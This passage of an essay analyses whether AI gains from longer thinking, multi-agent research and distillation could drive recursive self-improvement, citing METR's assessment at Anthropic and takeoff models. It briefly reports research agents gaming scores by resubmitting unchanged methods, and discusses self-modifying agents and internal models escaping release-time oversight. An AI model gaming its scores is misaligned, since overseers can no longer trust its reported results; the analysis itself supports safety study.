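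Errors are the other danger. If each of the 111 people in the prime-number tree has a 1% chance of making a mistake, and one mistake ruins the answer, the tree is right only 33% of the time. Having three people do every job and taking the majority answer would raise this to about 97% if their mistakes are independent. They may not be independent in HCH, because all three people are copies of Hugh. A misunderstanding that Hugh is prone to would affect every copy given the same question, so majority voting wouldn't remove it.

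In his history of inventions, Deutsch argues that jumps to universality happen only in digital systems, because a long process needs error correction. Digital machines can restore a slightly wrong signal to the nearest permitted value. Reasoning in words has no comparable mechanism except criticism, which works only if someone notices the mistake.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought, a research organisation, tested a small part of this idea with people and no machine learning. According to *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Ought wanted to know when a group can do complex cognitive work if each member sees very little of the context, an approach known as factored cognition.

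In Ought's (2020) experiment, an expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, true or not, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

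The judges were guessing when they had no argument. For arguments with subclaims, the best settings accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Arguments with quotations but no subclaims gave 65%, and the difference is well within the noise. Ought also chose the settings for subclaims after seeing the data, and three other ways of combining the same judgments gave accuracies of 67%, 59% and 55%. Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%.

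The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "kids" and "brats" as a comment on their maturity. Details throughout the review indicated that they were older, but no short quotation could convey this. Under one of the settings, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing. A reader of the whole review would have had little trouble with either problem, which supports the worry about insights that can't be divided into parts.

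Larger trees would also need much better judges. The arguments with subclaims had an average of 4.2 steps. If steps passed or failed independently, accepting 10 of 24 true claims would mean that a sound step passed about 81% of the time. Ought hoped eventually to test arguments five levels deep. If these branched at the same rate, they would have about 150 steps, and each sound step would have to pass 99.5% of the time for a true claim to have an even chance of being accepted. Judges might reach that rate if the steps were smaller and simpler, but Ought hadn't yet tried such steps.

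None of this tests for a threshold directly. The experts who built the arguments had read the whole review, so the judges only had to check work that someone else had divided up. The trees were also tiny compared with the ones Christiano imagines, so a poor result with four steps can't refute his claim about what happens when trees get much larger.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* comes closer to testing whether people can find solutions this way. Participants worked on a problem for ten minutes each and left notes for whoever came next. One problem needed a fast test for prime numbers. A participant could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, but someone first had to see that the test was needed.

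### Just below and just above

According to Deutsch, a system below the threshold can become very good at particular tasks without getting any closer to crossing it. He expects AI to arrive in a jump "starting from something much less powerful", and says chatbots are not getting closer to it by imitating people better. In his interview with Naval, he compares this with simulated evolution, in which artificial organisms improve for a while and then stop. Evolution in nature keeps producing new forms, and nobody knows what the simulations lack.

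A system above the threshold could understand anything but might still make no progress. Deutsch accepts that people could think for hundreds of thousands of years while inventing almost nothing. He blames cultures that trained children never to deviate from tradition. This explanation may be right, but it makes his theory hard to test, since he can count rapid progress as a sign of universality and attribute stagnation to suppression. It also means a plateau in an AI system's performance wouldn't prove that the system was below the threshold.

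In Christiano's framework, a tree below the threshold can't match the knowledge of every computation within the permitted compute, while a tree just above it can, using a bounded multiple of the compute. The two trees might perform equally well on every question anyone had asked them, because they differ only on computations that the weaker one can't match.

A simple model, which neither Deutsch nor Christiano uses, illustrates how hard it could be to predict a threshold. Suppose that each result a system works out lets it work out, on average, R more. If the first round produces one result, the system has (1 − Rⁿ)/(1 − R) results after n rounds.

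| R | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 63 | 100 |
| 1.01 | 10.5 | 170 | 2.1 million |

The systems with R at 0.99 and 1.01 are hard to tell apart for the first ten rounds, even though the first will never get past 100 results and the second has no limit. Every system with R below 1 levels off, so someone who had studied only weaker systems would have seen a ceiling each time and might well expect another. In this model they would at least get a warning, because the ceilings rise steeply as R approaches 1. They might get no warning if Deutsch is right that the jump starts from something much less powerful.

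The same uncertainty makes it unsafe to assume that a threshold is near. GPT-6 Astra's solutions to two open Erdős problems are new mathematics, not just imitation, but a system with a ceiling could have found them too. Deutsch doubts that any test could settle the question because he thinks nobody can prove what an AGI will never think without running it. Researchers could still examine the conditions that both arguments depend on, such as whether a system catches its mistakes faster than it makes them as its chains of reasoning grow longer.

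## Can many copies of a model do what a research community does?

A research community has varied members, records that outlast them, criticism, and newcomers who learn from the records. One long run of a model has little of this. Developers can try to supply these features by running many copies, giving them shared files, having some copies review the work of others, and starting new sessions that read the files. Making the copies different from one another is much harder than adding more of them.

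### Why copies make the same mistakes

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same knowledge and misconceptions. Given the same prompt, their answers differ only because the software picks each token partly at random. If the model gets a misleading yes-or-no question wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote among copies will usually be wrong too.

Suppose two groups of judges answer yes-or-no questions, and every judge is right 70% of the time on average. In the first group, each judge has an independent 70% chance of being right on every question. The second group consists of copies of one model. Each copy is right 80% of the time on three quarters of the questions, but only 40% of the time on the other quarter, which contain a trap. The table shows how often a majority vote is right.

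| Judges | Independent judges | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 80.2% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 78.8% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 75.5% |

As more votes are added, the independent judges' collective accuracy approaches 100%. The copies' accuracy peaks at about ten votes and then falls towards 75%, because a very large vote almost always produces the answer the model gives most often, and that answer is wrong on a quarter of the questions.

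Using different models helps less than one might expect. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges like these could never bring the total above 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. However, the right answers were the majority views of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be places where models read an ambiguous sentence differently from most people.

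More accurate models can make more similar mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Errors were about as correlated among strong models from different companies as among Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher correlations among models from the same developer, but also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

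A more varied group can also be less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller models to six strong ones, the panel's votes became equivalent to 3.8 independent votes, up from 1.9. But its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. Variety seems more useful when the members are about equally good. Using three small models of similar size, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* that two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones.

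A group of models may produce the right answer but be unable to identify it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

### More agents on the same budget

Agents can do more than vote, since they can divide up a task and read each other's work. But reading costs tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, calculates the cost of a debate in which K agents answer a question over T rounds, reading each other's previous answers from the second round on. If r is the share of a single attempt's tokens that the model writes itself, the debate uses as many tokens as

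KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts. With two rounds and r = 0.5, a debate between five agents costs as much as 20 attempts, and one between ten agents costs as much as 65.

Many studies nevertheless compare a team with a single attempt. In one of the nine studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited, single attempts were right 67.0% of the time and debates between five agents 71.5%. A vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time, so the discussion appears to have made the answers worse. Averaged across the studies, teams scored 4.2 points lower than single-agent methods that drew several samples or had a matched budget. Agents that all start with the same information can't get more of it by talking, although talking could still help them notice something they had missed.

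Teams also show little advantage in other comparisons. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents did better than teams on questions that require combining several facts when both had the same number of thinking tokens. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team only tied with a single agent, even with two to three times the compute. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found a small benefit from using multiple agents at comparable compute. Voting among one model's answers scored 68.7%, debate 70.0%, and a method that combines answers from five different models 71.4%.

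How much a team helps depends heavily on whether its members can work on separate parts of the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure with matched compute. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning game where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks.

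These are mostly small teams on tasks that one agent could attempt alone. Research communities are most useful on problems too large for one person, and *WybeCoder* (2026) is closer to that case. Its agents write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, splitting each proof into smaller goals and sharing what they find. Up to about 1,200 model calls, giving the whole budget to one team worked better than dividing it between two separate teams. With agents that worked through the task in sequence, dividing the budget became better after only about 22 calls. This suggests cooperation can make much larger budgets useful when the work divides well and a computer can check each part.

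A larger team also has to produce enough to justify the extra tokens it uses. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest in teams of about eight, but the total kept rising as the team grew. The experiment measured only the resources used, so it doesn't show which team size produced the best software.

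### Records that outlast a session

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built a system with several features of a research community. Its agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They could read a literature survey, a leaderboard, and a shared forum where every result appeared with its code.

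Each attempt started in a new session. The agent knew about its earlier attempts only from a memory file, so it was in much the same position as a newcomer reading the record. Even so, the best score kept rising over many attempts on all ten problems. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on the sycophancy problem to see which mattered. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the best method achieved. It fell from 23.3% to 17.1% without the forum, and from 29.4% to 20.7% without the literature survey. But they ran each condition only once, and the complete system's scores in the two comparisons differ by about six points, so the effects could be partly chance.

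The agents' methods were not very varied. On sycophancy, 98% of them trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Starting five agents from different human ideas didn't improve the results. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged to be novel, the scores were as good or better. In a separate behavioural test, though, the novel method did better on one problem and worse on another. A group may need less variety when it can measure every attempt, because it can keep improving one promising method.

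The agents also beat the best idea from 28 human researchers on each of the seven problems the researchers addressed, taking 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop each proposal but couldn't test or revise it, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per problem and kept the best. The comparison shows how useful making many attempts and scoring each one is, but not that the agents would outperform a community of people who could also run experiments.

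Agents can also get better scores without finding better methods. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a better score by chance.

### Evolutionary search

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) makes progress mainly by building on a record of earlier programs. It starts with a program and an automatic way to score it. The software picks high-scoring programs from an archive, shows them to a language model and asks for changes. It then runs and scores the new versions and adds good ones to the archive. One result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs.

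In Henrich's model of human communities, skills can disappear because people copy them imperfectly. An archive of programs keeps an exact copy of the best one, so a round of bad changes loses nothing. Progress continues as long as the language model sometimes finds an improvement to a program in the archive. But the search improves only what the scorer measures, which doesn't include whether a different problem would have been more worth solving.

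The Darwin Gödel Machine, a related system, searches for better agents. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes it as keeping an archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and selecting them by their scores on two programming benchmarks. An agent that gets better at programming may also get better at improving itself, which is the kind of feedback a reflection-based takeoff would need. However, parts of the search process stay fixed, and the benchmark scores can't go above 100%.

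### Criticism without an automatic score

Much research can't be scored automatically. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, before either paper was public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for GPUs. The papers' original authors graded the results as conference submissions and rejected both, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

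The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed computer faults and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial ideas were similar to the human authors' ideas, but the agents dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, often after small tests that couldn't justify the decision. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a larger budget alone probably wouldn't have helped.

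The agents also received plenty of criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems the human authors later raised, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance over many rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the research. It is unclear how good the reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

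The test covered only two papers, and the human graders knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

Without a reliable check, a group of agents might also agree on something false. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither agents nor people notice, leaving both confident in a wrong conclusion. Copies of the same model are of limited use as reviewers because they are likely to miss the same errors as the copy that did the work.

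### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

Computers can check some mathematical results, but others still need human readers. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much compute as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

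About 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Even for these, mathematicians have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

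Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on the affected work. OpenAI also revised 14 others. A growing library of results saves work only if the results are right, because errors in them can carry over into later work.

Records also have to be readable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Other copies of the model might be able to use such a manuscript, but people would struggle to check it or build on it.

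The release includes little information about how results depend on thinking time. OpenAI had earlier said that the model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is far more than three hours, but nobody has published results for the same problems at several thinking times. Outsiders also can't see which problems the model failed to solve.

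The model did not work in isolation from human mathematicians either. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier OpenAI paper used recent ideas from the literature without properly citing them. Two mathematicians also alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and data in its Navier–Stokes work, which the company denied.

### From thinking to learning

People who join a field eventually learn its main results well enough to use them without looking them up. A model with fixed weights must reread its notes in each session, which leaves less room in its context for the problem. Developers can avoid this by training a model on the results of its earlier reasoning.

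Christiano's version of this idea is called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, many copies of a model work together on a question, as in the HCH tree, to produce a better answer than one copy could give quickly. In the distillation step, developers train a new model to give such answers directly. The cycle then repeats with copies of the new model.

Suppose that thinking a hundred times longer raises performance by one level, and that distillation preserves half of the gain. After six rounds, the latest model's quick answers are three levels better than the first model's. The first model would have needed to think a million times longer per question to improve that much. If every round takes about the same amount of compute, performance rises steadily with total compute, even though each model's returns to thinking are logarithmic. But this works only if thinking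 a hundred times longer still adds a full level for each new model and distillation still preserves half of it.

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) is the best-known example of a similar process. It used much the same cycle of search and training as its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, but learned chess and shogi as well as Go, each from only the rules. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after about four hours of training, although it used thousands of specialised chips.

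AlphaGo Zero's ratings show how much a network can learn from search. Without search, the trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the first AlphaGo, which did use search. Searching before each move still added more than 2,000 points, raising AlphaGo Zero's rating to 5,185.

Every game of Go has a clear winner, so AlphaZero's training always had a reliable signal. A model learning from its own research could get a similar signal from formal proofs and some computer programs. In other areas, training could pass the model's mistakes on to the next one. For example, if OpenAI had trained a new model on all 722 manuscripts as first published, the training data would have included the argument with the sign error. Training only on results with checked proofs would avoid invalid arguments but leave out more than half of the main results.

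Whether this still counts as reflection depends partly on the definition. The new knowledge comes from the system's own reasoning, and people's brains also change when they learn from long thought. But distillation changes the weights, and the resulting new model may solve problems that the old one couldn't solve with any amount of compute. A plateau in the old model's performance therefore doesn't show where repeated rounds of thinking and training would stop producing gains.

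A takeoff that relied on distillation would depend on training runs, as AlphaGo Zero's progress did, though these can be short for small models. Chen and colleagues trained a model with each method for about 30 minutes on one GPU. This training changed how the models behaved and wasn't meant to make them more capable.

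## What would unlimited returns to thinking mean for takeoff?

Unlimited returns to thinking don't produce a takeoff by themselves. Even if a system's performance rises without limit as it thinks longer, that performance stays the same from year to year unless the system's budget grows or its thinking gets cheaper or better.

### Three routes to more capable AI

Developers can make AI more capable by training better models, letting an existing model think longer, or using the results of a model's thinking to train the next one.

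Training is slow and expensive, but a developer pays for it once and every copy of the model benefits. Extra thinking helps immediately but costs money on every task that uses it. Forethought points out that users can spend a thousand times the normal amount on one hard problem and nothing extra on the rest, which isn't possible with training. The essay's rule of thumb is that ten times more thinking improves a model about as much as five times more pre-training, the main stage of training.

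The third route is to train each new model on the previous one's reasoning, so that the long thinking is done once instead of every time. In a comment under *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Gwern argues that this is much of the point of a model like o1. Whenever the model eventually solves a problem, the developer can delete the dead ends from its reasoning and train the next model on what remains, so that the next model starts closer to the answer. AlphaGo Zero shows that this can work in a game, but Forethought warns that with language models the gains might level off quickly, each round might take too long, or the process might require ever larger models.

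### Growth without acceleration

Suppose each step up in capability needs ten times as much compute as the last, and compute budgets grow fourfold a year. Each step then takes about 1.7 years (log 10 / log 4), so capability rises without limit but at a constant rate.

If capability instead grows as the square root of compute, the same budget growth doubles it every year. After ten years it is about a thousand times higher, while the first system has gained six steps. But the growth rate is still constant, and in both cases progress stops when budgets stop growing. Quadrupling budgets every year for ten years would make them about a million times larger, which would require much cheaper computation as well as more money.

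### What acceleration requires

Progress can accelerate without ever faster growth in spending only if gains make thinking cheaper or better at a faster rate than problems get harder. In the earlier example, where each new method doubles a system's speed but takes twice as much work to find as the last, the system finds one every day. If each method takes only 1.5 times as much work as the last, the waits shrink from 24 hours to 18 and then 13.5, and in theory the system finds infinitely many methods within four days, though a real system would run into some other limit first.

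Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition of this kind for AI research. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves, and C the capability of AI models. An elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and the amount of compute held fixed, progress accelerates if

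ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) · ε(C, A) > 1.

The first term measures how much earlier discoveries help with new ones, like φ in the equation for the growth of knowledge. The second is the feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds even better algorithms. If the two terms sum to exactly 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If the sum is lower, growth gradually slows.

A model with fixed weights would need a similar loop in which it improved its notes and methods instead of building new models. Nobody has measured how strong such a loop is, so the available evidence is about AI that helps build its successors.

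Meeting the condition for a while doesn't guarantee that acceleration will continue. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, because AI will speed up some parts of the work more than others. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, rewriting it can at most double its speed. In an extreme case they describe, new algorithms help only at large scale. Capability is then min(A, T) · T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms can't raise capability above T² without more chips.

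AI might also get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration, in areas such as software and mathematics where answers are easy to check, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Would it be gradual or sudden?

Some people expect thinking-based progress to be gradual because it lets developers preview future abilities at high cost. They can give the current model a hundred times its usual thinking budget and see what it can do, without training a new one. If the price of thinking falls tenfold a year, an ability that costs a hundred times too much today will be affordable in two years, so a preview gives two years' warning. If AI research made the price fall a hundredfold a year, the warning would shrink to one year.

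Running a current model for longer can preview its successors' abilities only if the model can use the extra budget. Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off on FrontierMath in AISI's tests, so longer runs would probably not have revealed what their successors could do. A new kind of model could also have abilities that the old kind would not have shown however long it thought.

Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay that expensive thinking would delay the wide use of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each task needs a hundred times as much thinking, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. The first AI systems as capable as people might cost more than human workers, which would give researchers and governments time to study them before they changed society.

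*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* considers a scenario in which the developer of the first human-level AI can run several hundred million copies for a year. If each copy costs a thousand times more than expected, the developer can run only several hundred thousand. Their effect on the economy would be much more limited, but they would still far outnumber the researchers at any AI company. Gwern adds that when a model is very expensive to run, a developer may prefer to keep it private and use it to train a cheaper successor. High costs would then delay public use without delaying a takeoff inside the company, and outsiders might never see the intermediate models.

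The case for a fast takeoff rests on how quickly machines think. A model that produces 100 tokens a second around the clock works about 300 times as fast as a person who thinks at one token a second for eight hours a day. If it needs as many tokens as the person, it can do a year of the person's thinking in about 29 hours. So once a model can solve a kind of problem, it may do so very quickly.

But a model that needs a thousand times as many tokens as a person would take more than three years. Experiments also take time. If they take a tenth of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, speeding up the thinking 300 times makes the whole project only about 9.7 times as fast.

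These views are compatible because a new ability could first appear as an expensive demonstration, stay too expensive for most users, and still speed up research at the one company that could afford it. How much warning outsiders got would depend on whether the company told them.

### The estimates from September 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI's contribution to its own development was strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks, and rewrote their condition as a product of three numbers:

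- the return to research, meaning how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so they set this at 1.
- the rise in ECI for a given proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency. Their estimate of 6.5 means that tripling efficiency adds about seven points.
- the increase in research effort from each extra ECI point, which is the hardest to measure.

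The product exceeds 1 if each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the gain per point by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Even if Claude 3.7 Sonnet had not made them any more productive, the gain would be only 9% per point. The product would then be about 0.56, too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, but also that the gain per point has been rising.

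The result depends heavily on the first number. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, with research effort still tripling, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the product nearly 1.2, enough to sustain acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster, which would lower the product again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

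A second calculation from the paper's figures suggests the opposite. It estimates the gain from each ECI point by multiplying the share of research spending that goes to running AI by a number between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold. No company has published its share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low.

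Other measures showed that AI was contributing more, but not how much faster research was going. According to Anthropic figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

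Anthropic has its own threshold for a dramatic acceleration, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than more compute. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in its August risk report that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised the equivalent part of an earlier Anthropic report, partly for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI automated all of it.

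The futurist Ramez Naam was also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in late September 2026. Outsiders could then judge progress only from released models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that those models alone could support the claim that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, but was otherwise no faster than before.

### METR's report from inside Anthropic

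METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, has become the main evidence in this debate. It reports the results of 11 weeks of work at Anthropic, during which METR staff saw scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

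Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff told METR that they used models mainly as assistants, so the speed-up is faster training with AI's help, not a takeoff by thinking alone.

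METR's estimate depends on how it made the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, and was 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period, and that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers. Part of any increase in benchmark scores may also come from newer models thinking for longer on each question.

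Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that a doubled pace of progress understates AI's effect on research work. AI doesn't directly provide more chips or data, and research has diminishing returns. For example, if overall progress rose with the square root of research work, doubling progress would take four times as much work. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

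A doubled pace still doesn't mean the feedback can sustain itself. Let G be the product that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Each point of progress from other sources leads to G more points, which lead to G² more, and so on. If G stays constant and below 1, the total is 1/(1 − G) points.

| G | Eventual pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
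| 0.75 | 4 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | keeps rising |

With G at 0.5, the pace eventually doubles and stays there, as long as staff and compute keep growing at their old rates. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration and the pace has settled, G is about 0.4. But the acceleration is only about a year old, and if its effects are still building up, G could be much higher, even above 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model, in which progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and can start amplifying itself before anyone sees an acceleration. A better test is whether the speed-up keeps growing while staff and compute grow no faster than before.

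Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in this conclusion.

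Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

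### Forecasts and safety tests that use one budget

A forecast that AI will be able to do a certain job by a certain year should include the price of having AI do it. If prices fall tenfold a year, two forecasters who expect the same progress could give dates three years apart, because one accepts a system that costs a thousand times as much as a person and the other requires it to cost no more than a person.

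Safety tests have a similar problem. Suppose a developer considers a model safe to release if it can't complete dangerous four-hour tasks, and tests it with $8 per task. All three example curves from the first section give a reach of two hours at that budget, so the model passes. With $512 per task, its reach would be 2.3 hours on the curve that levels off, four hours on the logarithmic curve and eight on the power law, so it would fail on the last two. Someone planning serious harm might well spend $512, and if prices fell tenfold a year, the same thinking would cost $8 in less than two years.

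Testing a model at several budgets would show how fast its reach is still rising as the budget grows. The largest budget should at least match what a well-funded attacker might spend, plus an allowance for prices falling while the model remains available. This could be expensive, but developers could limit the cost by using the largest budgets only for the most dangerous kinds of task.

Rules based on training compute also miss the effect of thinking time. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Forethought estimates that a model trained with a tenth of that, 10²⁴, could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much compute for thinking. Many methods level off well before such an increase, but on a set of visual puzzles, OpenAI's o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without levelling off. A lower threshold for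 models trained to reason at length would cover more of them, but it would make the rule more complicated, and the danger would still depend on how much computing power the user had.

Forethought also points out that the Act requires oversight only when a company deploys a model, so a developer could use a powerful model internally to train its successors without triggering the rule. METR's data from Anthropic included three internal models that scored higher than any the company had released. Tests before release would come too late to detect an acceleration driven by such models, so Forethought recommends that companies disclose what their most capable systems can do now and what they plan to build next.
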